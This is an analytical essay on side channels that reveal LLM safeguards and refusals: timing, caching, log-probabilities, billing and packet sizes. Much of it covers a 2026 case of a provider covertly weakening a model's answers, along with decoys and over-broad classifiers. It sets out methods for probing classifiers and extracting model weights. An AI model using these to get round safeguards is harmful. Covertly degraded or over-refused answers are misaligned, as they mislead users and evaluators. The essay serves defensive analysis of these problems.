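For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters and collected 250 response times for prompts that could be in the cache and 250 for prompts that could not. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared at least one cache among all their customers. Each test cost less than nine dollars. At least five providers made changes after the researchers informed them.

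Gu and colleagues tried to recover other people's prompts from response times, one token at a time, as the padding attack recovers bytes, but couldn't reliably detect a single additional cached token. Repeating the measurement was also difficult, because the attacker's own request puts the prompt in the cache. With short prompts, the timing difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

A cache could in principle also reveal which layer refused a request. If the main model reads a long prompt before refusing it, the cache may contain the whole prompt, and a harmless request with the same beginning would then get a faster reply. There would be no speedup if the input classifier blocked the prompt before the model read it, because nothing from the prompt would be cached. The provider could prevent this leak by never caching refused prompts.

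Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user, which stops the leak between users and probably keeps most of the time saved. They also mention delaying cached replies until they look uncached. *Mirage* (2026) develops this second idea. An attacker has to try many different continuations of the same beginning, which ordinary users don't do, so the defence can look for this pattern. The system still uses the shared cache, which saves the provider computation, but it delays the reply, so users lose the extra speed.

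### Making everything take equally long

Delaying fast replies can hide refusals too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which proposes improvements to a security design for AI agents, recommends that programs take the same time whether they succeed or fail. Otherwise, an error that depends on a secret can leak one bit each time the program runs. For a language model, how much delay is needed depends on what the provider wants to hide.

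If the text openly says that the system has refused, the provider only needs to make all refusals take the same time. In the example system, holding every reply until at least two seconds after the request would make the input classifier's refusals (0.1 seconds) and the model's short ones (1.6 seconds) arrive at the same time. Longer answers wouldn't be delayed if users receive them in one piece. Refusals by the output classifier would still stand out, since they can come at any point in an answer.

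Hiding a refusal behind a decoy or an unlabelled fallback adds more delay, because its timing has to match that of real answers. For example, a provider might use ready-made decoys and hold each one until 10.6 seconds, the time of a typical answer. If the input classifier flags 1% of requests, each flagged request takes 10.5 seconds longer, which adds only about 0.1 seconds to the average over all requests. Waiting also uses almost no computing power.

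But if every decoy takes exactly 10.6 seconds, an attacker will soon recognise that number. The provider has to choose delays that vary as real answers do and suit the decoy's length. Adding a delay also can't help when a decoy is already late. In the example, a decoy written after a refusal takes 1.5 seconds too long, so the provider would have to slow all real answers by 1.5 seconds or start writing a decoy for every request before knowing whether it will need one.

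The strictest option is to release every reply after the same fixed time. If the longest answers take 60 seconds, a typical user waits 60 seconds instead of 10.6. The provider could set the time at 30 seconds and let longer answers run over, but any reply that took more than 30 seconds would be recognisable as a real answer.

Padding can add less overhead when replies have similar lengths. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie calculated the overhead of delaying translations so that all languages took as long as the slowest. It was about 13% for two models but 93% for a third, which needed about twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages.

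Padding delays users much more when replies are streamed. Someone using the example system normally sees the first words after 0.6 seconds and can read while the model writes. To be able to replace the answer at any point, the provider has to hold all of it back until the last check, so the first words appear after 10.6 seconds. Streaming also lets an attacker take hundreds of timing measurements per reply instead of one, including when an interrupted answer stops.

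Carlini and Nasr suggest sending tokens at a fixed rate, with an empty message whenever no token is ready. Sending one message every 10 ms caused almost no delay but increased traffic by 50% to 300%. Sending one every 80 ms increased traffic by less than 10% but delayed each token by 4 to 13 ms, or 2 to 6.5 seconds over 500 tokens. A fixed rate hides the gaps between tokens, but the attacker can still see how long the reply is. To hide an early stop, the provider would have to keep sending empty messages for as long as a normal answer would take, and the user would see an unfinished sentence during that time.

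### Limiting the leak instead

A provider for which a single fixed response time is impractical could allow a few fixed times instead. Zhang, Askarov and Myers note in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that the exact time of an event can in principle carry an unlimited amount of information. If replies can arrive only after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds, the timing of each reply carries at most $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits.

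This rounding at most doubles the response time of any reply that takes at least a second. In the example system, the ordinary answer and the fallback would both arrive after 16 seconds. The 250-token decoy and a genuine answer of the same length would both arrive after 8 seconds. But these matches depend on chance. If a genuine answer took 7 seconds and a decoy of the same length took 8.5, they would arrive after 8 and 16 seconds, so rounding would widen the gap from 1.5 seconds to 8.

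*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposed a way to limit the total leak over many replies. A program between the service and its users predicts when each reply will be ready and holds any early reply until that time. If a reply is late, users can see that the prediction failed, and the program changes to a slower schedule. Response times reveal information only through these failures. The paper showed that methods of this kind can keep the leak within any chosen limit, though they slow the service down.

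A simple version shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the program first allows one second per reply and doubles the time whenever a reply is late, up to a maximum of 32 seconds. It can double the time at most five times. Anyone who knows at which replies this happened can work out the whole pattern of delays. Each doubling happened at one of the $n$ replies or not at all, so there are at most $(n+1)^5$ patterns, and

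$$\text{total leak} \le 5\,\log_2(n+1)$$

For 10,000 replies, this is about 66 bits, while the limit with the six allowed durations would be about 26,000 bits.

It is hard to predict how long a language model will take to answer. The first ordinary answer in the example takes 10.6 seconds and would push the schedule to 16 seconds. One long answer would push it to 32, and every later reply would then take that long, even a one-word answer. The program can do better if it bases its predictions on things the user already knows, such as the length of the prompt and the maximum length they requested. These predictions reveal nothing new because the user could have made them too, and a simulatable refusal follows the same principle.

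The provider also has to decide which accounts share a schedule. If each account has its own, an attacker with thousands of accounts gets a new allowance of bits with each one. If all accounts share one, a single user who asks for a very long answer slows everyone else down.

A limit on the total leak also doesn't protect any particular reply. Sixty-six bits is very little compared with a long confidential document, but whether the system blocked a particular request is at most one bit. If that request is the one that breaks the schedule, its timing can fully reveal whether it was blocked.

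## What token-level data reveals

A service can reveal how it produced a reply even if the wording and total response time give nothing away. Besides the text, a service may expose several things about the tokens (words or word fragments) that the model reads and writes:

- log-probabilities, which show how probable each token was
- the number of input and output tokens
- the charge, which usually depends on those numbers
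- the size and timing of the pieces in which a streamed answer arrives
- the point at which the stream stops

The person sending the requests may see all of these. An eavesdropper sees only the encrypted pieces.

### How close the model came to answering

Before writing each token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

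$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The log-probability is the logarithm of $p_i$. Some services return it for the generated token and a few of the most likely alternatives.

Suppose two wordings of a request both get the reply "I can't help with that", but the model had a 0.1% chance of starting an answer to the first and a 0.2% chance of starting an answer to the second. An attacker who sees only the text would need about 30,000 requests to tell these chances apart with a 1% risk of error, and nearly all of the requests would be refused. An attacker who sees log-probabilities needs only one reply to each wording, and can then build on the better wording even though neither has worked. This helps explain why Kaneko and Baldwin's attacks needed only about a tenth as many queries with access to logits.

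*Steering to Say No* (2026) turns these probabilities into a refusal score. If $R$ is a set of tokens that often begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", the score for a request $x$ is

$$\mathcal{T}(x) = \log \sum_{t \in R} p_t - \log \sum_{t \notin R} p_t$$

In the example, the score falls from 6.9 to 6.2, while any small test would show a 100% refusal rate for both wordings.

The score is only a rough guide, because a token such as "I" can begin an answer as well as a refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the log-probability of a longer opening, "I can't", which covered about 88% of a small Llama model's refusals. But the log-probability was higher for a refused prompt than for an answered one only 76% of the time.

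Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, got much better results by using all the available first-token probabilities. They trained a simple classifier on about 3,000 chats to predict whether a reply would be a refusal, a greeting, an acknowledgement of thanks or a real answer. The classifier was right 97% to 98% of the time even for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which exposed only their 20 most likely tokens. However, the researchers seem to have labelled every harmful prompt as a refusal without checking what the model wrote, so the result may mainly show that the first token separates obviously harmful prompts from ordinary ones. Borderline prompts, which matter most to an attacker, would be harder to classify.

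The same data can reveal a developer's private instructions. Kainan and Zychlinski asked three small models for a Black Forest cake recipe, with and without a system prompt that forbade it. The ban moved the first-token probabilities towards those of ordinary refusals. A weaker instruction might shift the probabilities in the same way without changing the reply.

Log-probabilities describe the main model, not a separate safeguard classifier. But if a classifier blocks the prompt before the model runs, there are no log-probabilities to return, and an attacker could tell from their absence which layer refused. A provider that wants uniform refusals would have to omit log-probabilities from every refusal, including those the model writes.

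### Copying part of a model

Exposed probabilities can also reveal facts about the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

In its last step, a model multiplies an internal list of $h$ numbers by a fixed table of weights to get one logit per token. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while $h$ is typically a few thousand. Every set of logits is therefore a combination of the same $h$ patterns, whatever the prompt. Someone who collects more than $h$ sets will find that each new one is a combination of earlier ones, which reveals $h$. The patterns also reveal the table of weights, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

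No service returned all its logits. But OpenAI and Google let users add a "logit bias", which raises or lowers the logits of chosen tokens, and an attacker could use it to reveal logits the service didn't return. The researchers spent about $200 to find $h$ for one version of GPT-3.5, and OpenAI confirmed the value of $h$. They estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost about $2,000 but didn't try it.

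Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. The layer alone wouldn't let anyone bypass a safeguard. But the attack shows how much information a single number can leak. Their best method recovered each logit to about 23 bits of precision, whereas a yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces, using defences like those the paper suggests, to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Providers could remove logit bias, but developers use it to control a model's output, for example to keep it to a required format. Replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of that control. Providers could also forbid using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

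A provider could also limit the number of biased requests per prompt. The limit must not depend on the model's hidden dimension $h$, or it would reveal $h$, much as a refusal that depends on a secret reveals the secret. In one experiment, adding meaningless dimensions to GPT-2 made the model appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

When Kainan and Zychlinski published in October 2025, GPT-4o (through Microsoft's cloud) and Gemini 2.0 Flash still returned their top 20 log-probabilities. Both models are now old, and a provider can set different limits for each model. The sample refusals in Anthropic's documentation include token counts but no log-probabilities.

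### Where a stream stops

When a classifier cuts off a streamed answer, the attacker keeps the text that has already arrived. The attacker also learns that the prompt passed the input check and how far the answer got.

Suppose answers run to 500 tokens and the classifier checks after every ten. It could stop the answer at any of 50 points or let it finish, so the outcome can carry up to $\log_2 51 \approx 5.7$ bits. If one wording gets 40 tokens before the cut and another gets 400, an attacker would probably build on the second. This can mislead them, because a long harmless introduction also delays the cut.

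A fallback to another model can reveal exactly where a classifier stopped a streamed answer. According to Anthropic, the substitute model continues from the partial text, with a marker where one model's output ends and the other's begins. Deleting the marker might not hide the switch, since the two models may differ in style and speed.

The timing of the pieces in a stream can also expose a deliberate delay. If a system holds back the first piece while the model keeps writing, the next pieces pile up and then arrive in a burst. *Mirage* avoids this by delaying every piece by the same amount, which preserves the gaps between them. A provider that holds back the start of an answer until a classifier finishes would have to do the same.

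### Counts and charges

A refusal without any text can still come with a token count. Anthropic's sample of an early refusal has a usage record with 412 input tokens and no output tokens. AWS's sample for Claude Fable 5 also has no text but lists one output token. A program that relied on an output count of zero to recognise early refusals would therefore catch the one in Anthropic's sample but miss the one in AWS's.

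The bill alone can reveal when the system refused as well as why. Anthropic charges for an early refusal only in some categories, but once an answer has started, it charges for the input and the streamed output in every category. Suppose input costs $10 per million tokens, output costs $50 per million, and a prompt has 1,000 tokens. An early "cyber" refusal is free, an early "bio" refusal costs one cent, and a refusal after 200 output tokens costs two cents in either category.

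Token counts can also reveal a hidden fallback, because models may divide the same text into different tokens. In Anthropic's sample fallback record, the same request has 535 input tokens on Claude Fable 5 and 412 on Claude Opus 4.8. These figures are illustrative, but a real difference like this would identify the substitute model even if the provider removed its name.

A decoy has the same problem. Suppose the model refuses in 50 tokens and another program replaces the refusal with a 250-token decoy. If the usage record shows 50 tokens, an attacker can see that it doesn't match the text. OpenAI has published GPT-4o's tokenizer, so anyone can count the tokens in its output. To hide the replacement, the provider would have to count the decoy's tokens as if the main model had written them, and charge for them. An honest user who received a decoy by mistake would then pay for a false answer.

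### What an eavesdropper sees

The encryption that protects web traffic hides the content of each message but preserves its length, apart from a constant:

$$\text{size of ciphertext} = \text{size of plaintext} + C$$

If a service sends each token separately, the packet sizes reveal the token lengths. For example, if a refusal begins "I'm sorry, but I can't" and the service divides this opening into six tokens, their lengths in characters, including spaces, are 3, 6, 1, 4, 2 and 6. A stock refusal would produce the same sequence every time, so an eavesdropper could learn to recognise it without decrypting anything.

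In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Some services then began to pad their messages or group several tokens together.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could still pick out conversations on one sensitive topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and recorded only the size and timing of the encrypted pieces of each reply. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic and tested them on 20 versions of the question held out of training.

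The classifiers' score was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are really on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The paper's text gives this figure as above 98%, but its table shows only 13 models at 98% or more. The lowest score was 71%, for an Amazon model. Packet sizes were usually more informative than timing, which alone gave an average score of about 71%.

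Real eavesdroppers would have to find rare conversations among many others. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with one conversation on the target topic for every 10,000 unrelated ones. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could find 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

That projection rests on very few cases. For several models, precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when recall rises from 20% to 50%. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations (a fifth of the collection) would produce exactly this drop. Even if a sample of that size produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as about one in 800, in which case only about 1.5% of the flagged conversations would be on the topic. The researchers advise a conservative reading. All their target questions were versions of one narrow question, so the answers were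 probably more alike than those in a broad topic such as politics.

### The fixes and later tests

McDonald and Bar Or began informing providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied. According to *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own account of the research, OpenAI and Microsoft add a field called "obfuscation" with random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed response. Mistral adds a similar field called "p". OpenAI's developer library includes this padding by default but lets developers turn it off to save bandwidth.

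When McDonald and Bar Or tested Microsoft's fix on GPT-4o mini, the score fell from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk too small to matter in practice. A score of 92.9% doesn't obviously support this, and the researchers give no figures for rare conversations after the fix. But even without padding, they projected a precision of only 2.3% for this model at 10% recall.

Random padding hides the length of individual tokens better than the length of whole answers. If each token gets 0 to 15 extra characters at random, the total padding over 500 tokens has a standard deviation of about 100 characters, while the answer has about 2,250. An eavesdropper can therefore subtract the average padding and estimate the answer's length to within about 5%. Padding every piece to the same size would prevent this, but the number and timing of the pieces would still be visible.

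In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of deploying language models and found full defences in only one. They identified the topic of medical and legal conversations about 90% of the time. Their system then used language models to reconstruct about 70% of what both sides had written, on average. The attacker in these tests could send thousands of queries to the same specialised application to learn its traffic patterns.

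NetEcho doesn't settle whether the newer padding works. It describes OpenAI's developer interface as unpadded, so its data probably predate the August fix. It does identify a gap that the fix can't close, because OpenAI's padding protects only the connection to a developer's server. The developer's application then sends the answer to the user over another connection, often without padding.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) used small open models on the team's own server, so it didn't test the padding that OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI now use. The team could tell which of ten models had produced the traffic, and was right 97.7% of the time. This suggests that an eavesdropper might notice when a service falls back to another model. The team could also sort prompts into six categories, one of them adversarial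 requests, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. Each category had only ten prompts, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise particular prompts. No independent team appears to have published a test of the providers' padding.

### Comparing the remedies

A provider can return less precise log-probabilities instead of withholding them, but it has to round the underlying probabilities rather than their logarithms. For example, probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2% both round to zero at whole percentages. Their natural logarithms, −6.9 and −6.2, round to −7 and −6, so an attacker could still tell them apart. Withholding log-probabilities only from flagged requests would reveal which requests were flagged.

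Coarse billing can also leak information. If a provider adds input and output tokens together and rounds up to the next thousand, an attacker could choose a prompt length just below a boundary so that even a short output raises the charge. Rounding the output separately would prevent this. Daily totals hide individual charges, but an attacker could send the same request all day and divide the total by the number of requests.

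McDonald and Bar Or simulated two alternatives to padding as defenses against eavesdropping. Sending GPT-4o mini's tokens in groups of five lowered the attack's score from 98.2% to 94.8%, and adding fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Grouping lowered the score much more on most of the other models they tried. But Alibaba's Qwen models already grouped about four tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99% on them.

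| Remedy | Loss to developers | Added delay or traffic | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold log-probabilities | Can't use them to spot and stop useless replies early | None | How often the model refuses when an attacker repeats a request |
| Round probabilities | Less precise scores | None | Large changes in the chance of refusal |
| Check the whole answer before release | No streaming | In the earlier example, the first words arrive after 10.6 seconds instead of 0.6 | Total time, token counts and charges |
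| Coarse billing | Harder to trace or pass on the cost of a request | None | Averages over many requests |
| Random padding | Almost none | A little more traffic | Timing, number of pieces and approximate length |
| Groups of five tokens | Text appears less smoothly | About 0.1 seconds per group at 50 tokens a second | Group sizes and timing |
| Fake packets | Almost none | Two to three times the traffic | Some of the size and timing pattern |

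Stronger protection against eavesdroppers exists, but it adds a lot of delay and traffic. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) reviews defences for Tor, a network that hides which websites people visit. One strong defence, Tamaraw, increased delay by 78% and traffic by 135%. Lighter defences add less overhead, but recent attacks still identified websites with over 90% accuracy.

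Checking the whole answer before release also helps against eavesdroppers if the service then sends it in one piece. They can see only the total size and time, and the provider can round both up. Microsoft advises people worried about eavesdropping to turn streaming off. A user might accept the wait for a short answer to a sensitive question, but the delay would be much harder to accept for a long answer.

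## What honest users lose when a refusal is hidden

Padding, delays and missing detail all inconvenience honest users, but those users can still tell when a system has declined unless the provider hides the refusal itself. Anthropic tried hiding refusals in June 2026 with its model Claude Fable 5 and gave it up within two days.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a system card, a 319-page document on the model's tests and safeguards. The company has since revised the card, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage. In that passage, Anthropic said it would make the model less effective at frontier LLM development, meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Its examples included systems for training a model across many machines and the design of specialised chips. Users would not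 see these interventions. Anthropic would weaken Fable's own answers rather than switch to another model, and would do so by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal calculations or adjusting a small number of weights.

The safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation were visible from the start. In its launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users about every fallback in those three areas. The post didn't mention the hidden safeguard, so customers had to find it in the card.

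Press accounts of the case conflict. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable quietly sent requests to a lesser model and that Anthropic hadn't documented the restriction. The original card contradicts both claims. Like the original card, Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes a weakened answer from Fable itself. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) also describes the first safeguard as a change to Claude's capabilities while it was running.

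Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Outsiders couldn't check this because the safeguard left no visible trace. The effect on those few customers would also be much larger than the overall figure. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened at least 30% of their answers. AI developers probably send more than average, so the share would probably be smaller.

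Late on 10 June, US time, Anthropic's developer account apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. The full statement is in frb's online post, *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

The weakened answers were real answers made worse, so they weren't decoys in the strict sense. But like decoys, they gave honest users no sign that the system had held anything back, which is the feature of a decoy that matters most to those users.

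### The argument for hiding

In the same statement, Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Its argument has four steps:

1. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard to learn what it flags.
2. A visible safeguard must therefore be robust, which takes time to achieve, and until then it has to cover many harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones.
3. Attackers can't probe a hidden safeguard in this way, so it can target forbidden requests narrowly.
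4. A narrow safeguard flags fewer honest users, so hiding it is better for them.

The argument for hiding refusals is right that a visible refusal helps people learn what the classifier flags, as the search by Davies and colleagues showed. The blogger thezvi makes the same point in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writing that a visible downgrade lets anyone test what the classifier flags. Users soon posted tips, perhaps as jokes, about which words to avoid.

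The third step is weaker because an attacker who can't see a flag can still test whether an answer is any good. Much of frontier LLM development is engineering, where it's easy to check whether a program runs and how fast. A company able to train a competing model also employs people who can recognise poor advice about training one. Hiding the safeguard would have slowed probing, since measuring quality takes longer than reading a notice. But it would probably have misled students and small research groups more often than the well-funded rivals it was meant to stop.

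Weakening an answer without anyone noticing is also difficult. According to Anthropic, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which an alert user might well have spotted.

The claim that false positives are few depends on what counts as a false positive. Suppose a university researcher studying energy use asks how to divide a training run among many machines. The classifier is meant to flag that subject, so Anthropic might count the flag as correct, while the researcher would call it a mistake. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build competing models, but people can ask the same technical question for other reasons.

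Critics also disputed the motive. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Goldman reports that Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI replied that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. A commercial motive would give users less reason to accept a safeguard they can't see, though it wouldn't make the argument about probing wrong.

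### What the affected users can't do

A user who doesn't know about a refusal can't appeal it, and doesn't know to rephrase the question, try another model or ask a colleague. They might spend days checking their own work for an error that was in the model's answer, and pay Fable's full price for that answer.

The provider also loses feedback when a refusal is hidden. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it asked users to report mistaken flags and said that these reports help it tune its classifiers. Users can't report a mistake they can't see, so a hidden safeguard may appear to have few false positives partly because nobody complains about them.

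Hidden limits also distort evaluations. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, but in 20.9% of its trials a safeguard fired and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Opus 4.8 itself scored 82.7%.

Because the fallback was visible, a reader can ask how much of the gap it explains. If Mythos's average applied to the unflagged trials and Opus's to the flagged ones, Fable's score would have been

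$$0.791 \times 88.0 + 0.209 \times 82.7 \approx 86.9$$

The actual score was 2.6 points lower. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average, the switch partway through may have hurt performance, or the difference may be chance. An evaluator could examine the flagged trials to find out. With a hidden safeguard, the evaluator would see only a score of 84.3% and might conclude that the underlying model was weaker than it is. Research on how well models can do AI research would suffer most, because the hidden safeguard targeted that subject.

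When a safeguard is hidden, honest users doubt many more answers than it affects. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He could not tell which of the answers he received, if any, Anthropic had weakened.

The blogger thezvi argues that this doubt outweighs the benefit of a narrow safeguard. He compares hidden limits on 0.03% of queries with visible fallbacks on 0.3%, and supposes that the hidden limits make people suspicious about 3% of their queries. In 10,000 queries, that is three weakened answers, 30 visible fallbacks and 300 suspected answers. Suppose a weakened answer wastes an hour, a visible fallback wastes five minutes and checking a suspected answer takes one minute. Users then lose $3 \times 60 + 300 = 480$ minutes with the hidden safeguard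 and $30 \times 5 = 150$ minutes with the visible one. These times are invented, but in this example checking suspected answers alone takes 300 minutes, twice the total lost with the visible safeguard.

Anthropic could have avoided the doubt for a while by not mentioning the safeguard. That would have been more deceptive, and people would probably have reacted worse when they found out.

Hidden safeguards are harder to find by testing than changes made through training. thezvi also makes the fair objection that every provider already uses training to shape its models' answers in ways users can't see. But training changes the model for everyone, so an evaluation will usually pick up the effect, while a hidden safeguard acts on only some requests.

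### What happened after the safeguard became visible

In its statement, Anthropic warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

Fable's visible classifiers were already so broad that the question "What is protein?" caused a fallback on 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. This happened before the reversal and concerned biology, so making the hidden safeguard visible did not cause it.

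Two months later, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked rather than delay the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still cause a fallback.

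Fallbacks remained visible throughout this change, so a provider can make a visible classifier much narrower if it has time. The first large cut was probably the easiest, since the original classifier blocked nearly everything. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research (work that could help or harm), but gives no figures for what it misses. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, reports that in the meantime some users' sessions stopped midway through harmless tasks.

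Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists frontier LLM development, whose safeguard had been hidden, among the three categories with the lowest false-positive rates in September 2026. The ranking is only relative, and Anthropic doesn't publish the rates. But three months after the frontier-development classifier became visible, it was apparently more precise than the cybersecurity classifier. This suggests that hiding a safeguard mainly lets a provider release a model sooner, and that there are other ways to protect honest users from false positives.

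### Why most decoys could go to honest users

When a system mistakes an honest user for an attacker and visibly refuses the request, the user goes to another model. If the system used decoys, the same mistake would give that user a false answer. The number of such mistakes depends heavily on how rare attackers are.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are attempts at misuse. A detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest requests. If the service answers every flagged request with a decoy, attackers receive 950 decoys and honest users receive about 10,000. More than nine in ten decoys therefore mislead honest users.

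In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is misuse, the detector catches a share $d$ of it, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest requests, the share of decoys that go to honest users is

$$\frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi) + d\pi}$$

The table gives the results for the same service with different false-positive rates.

| Honest requests wrongly flagged | Decoys to honest users | Decoys to attackers | Share to honest users |
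|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 950 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 950 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 950 | 51% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 950 | 10% |

To keep the honest share down to 1%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest request in a million.

Counting people instead of requests makes the imbalance greater. If each attacker sends 100 of the malicious requests, there are ten attackers, while the 10,000 mistaken decoys may reach thousands of honest users.

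Anthropic expected to affect only 0.03% of traffic, but that could include many requests from honest users. In the example service, it would be 3,000 requests. Even if the safeguard caught all 1,000 attempts at misuse, the other 2,000 would come from honest users. The real proportion from honest users could be higher or lower, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how common misuse was.

Someone who sends 1,000 honest requests a month to a service with a 0.1% false-positive rate would receive one decoy a month on average, with no way to tell which answer was false. False positives cluster by topic, so a poet might never receive a decoy while a toxicologist received several a day. The toxicologist is also more likely to act on a false answer about a dangerous substance.

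### What developers promise about refusing

Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should think and behave, seems to forbid this kind of concealment. According to the passage quoted in thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, if Claude helps with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It should avoid "deceptively sandbagging", which means giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons for declining, but it should be open about not helping.

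The constitution distinguishes hiding the reason for a refusal from hiding the refusal itself. By that standard, a uniform refusal is acceptable because the user knows that the system declined, but not why. A decoy or a fallback that the provider disguises as the original model is not acceptable.

Anthropic published the constitution on 21 January 2026, less than five months before it released Fable 5. Mor, Abend and colleagues write in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that it covers Claude's mainline, general-purpose models and that its main audience is Claude itself. Anthropic could therefore argue that the hidden safeguard didn't break the rule, because the company weakened the answers from outside and Claude didn't choose to. That defence is unconvincing, because a user who received a weakened answer would be just as misled whether the model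 or the company had decided to weaken it.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. When it introduced the 2025 version, OpenAI said the document was meant to cover all the reasons for which its models should refuse. Publishing a list of possible reasons lets users understand the policy without telling an attacker which reason applied to a particular request. The same version told models not to mislead users by default, either by making false statements, as a decoy would, or by deliberately leaving out something that would materially change users' understanding, as a hidden limit would.

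Both documents deal mainly with how the model behaves, so they don't fully cover the classifiers, rewriting programs and substitute models that a provider adds. A provider could close this gap by promising that no part of its system will present a withheld or weakened answer as a full one. That promise would rule out decoys, unless the provider openly made an exception for attackers.

### Less harmful alternatives

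A plain refusal with a coarse reason, such as "an automated safety check stopped this request", gives honest users most of what they need. Users know to look elsewhere, and evaluators can count the refusals, but users may not know what to change. Anthropic notes that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Naming the file responsible would save an honest user a lot of work, but it could also help an attacker find the flagged passage. The provider could give that detail only to accounts with a good record.

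An appeal lets the provider correct a mistaken refusal without putting an explanation in the refusal message. After the Fable reversal, Anthropic pointed users to feedback buttons in its applications and an appeal form for developers. An attacker could also appeal and learn from the outcome, but they would learn far less from a slow review than from an automated search, and they would risk having someone examine their account. However, a slow review doesn't help someone who needs an answer today. Anthropic says it uses reports to improve its classifiers, so a complaint may help later users more than the person who makes it.

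Verified access helps the specialists who suffer most from false positives. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes one programme for people doing defensive security work and another for life sciences organisations. A provider that has verified a toxicology laboratory can relax the relevant classifier for that laboratory and keep it strict for everyone else. Fewer honest specialists then trigger the strict classifier, so a larger share of its flags are for real misuse.

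Verification excludes people who can't prove a professional need. The life sciences programme is for organisations, which leaves out independent researchers and many students. Attackers may also steal or buy a verified account, so the provider still has to monitor these accounts. The two help pages list no similar programme for frontier LLM development, the field the hidden safeguard covers. Verification would be harder to apply there because Anthropic is worried about legitimate companies as well as impostors, and proof of identity doesn't show whether a company has adequate safeguards.

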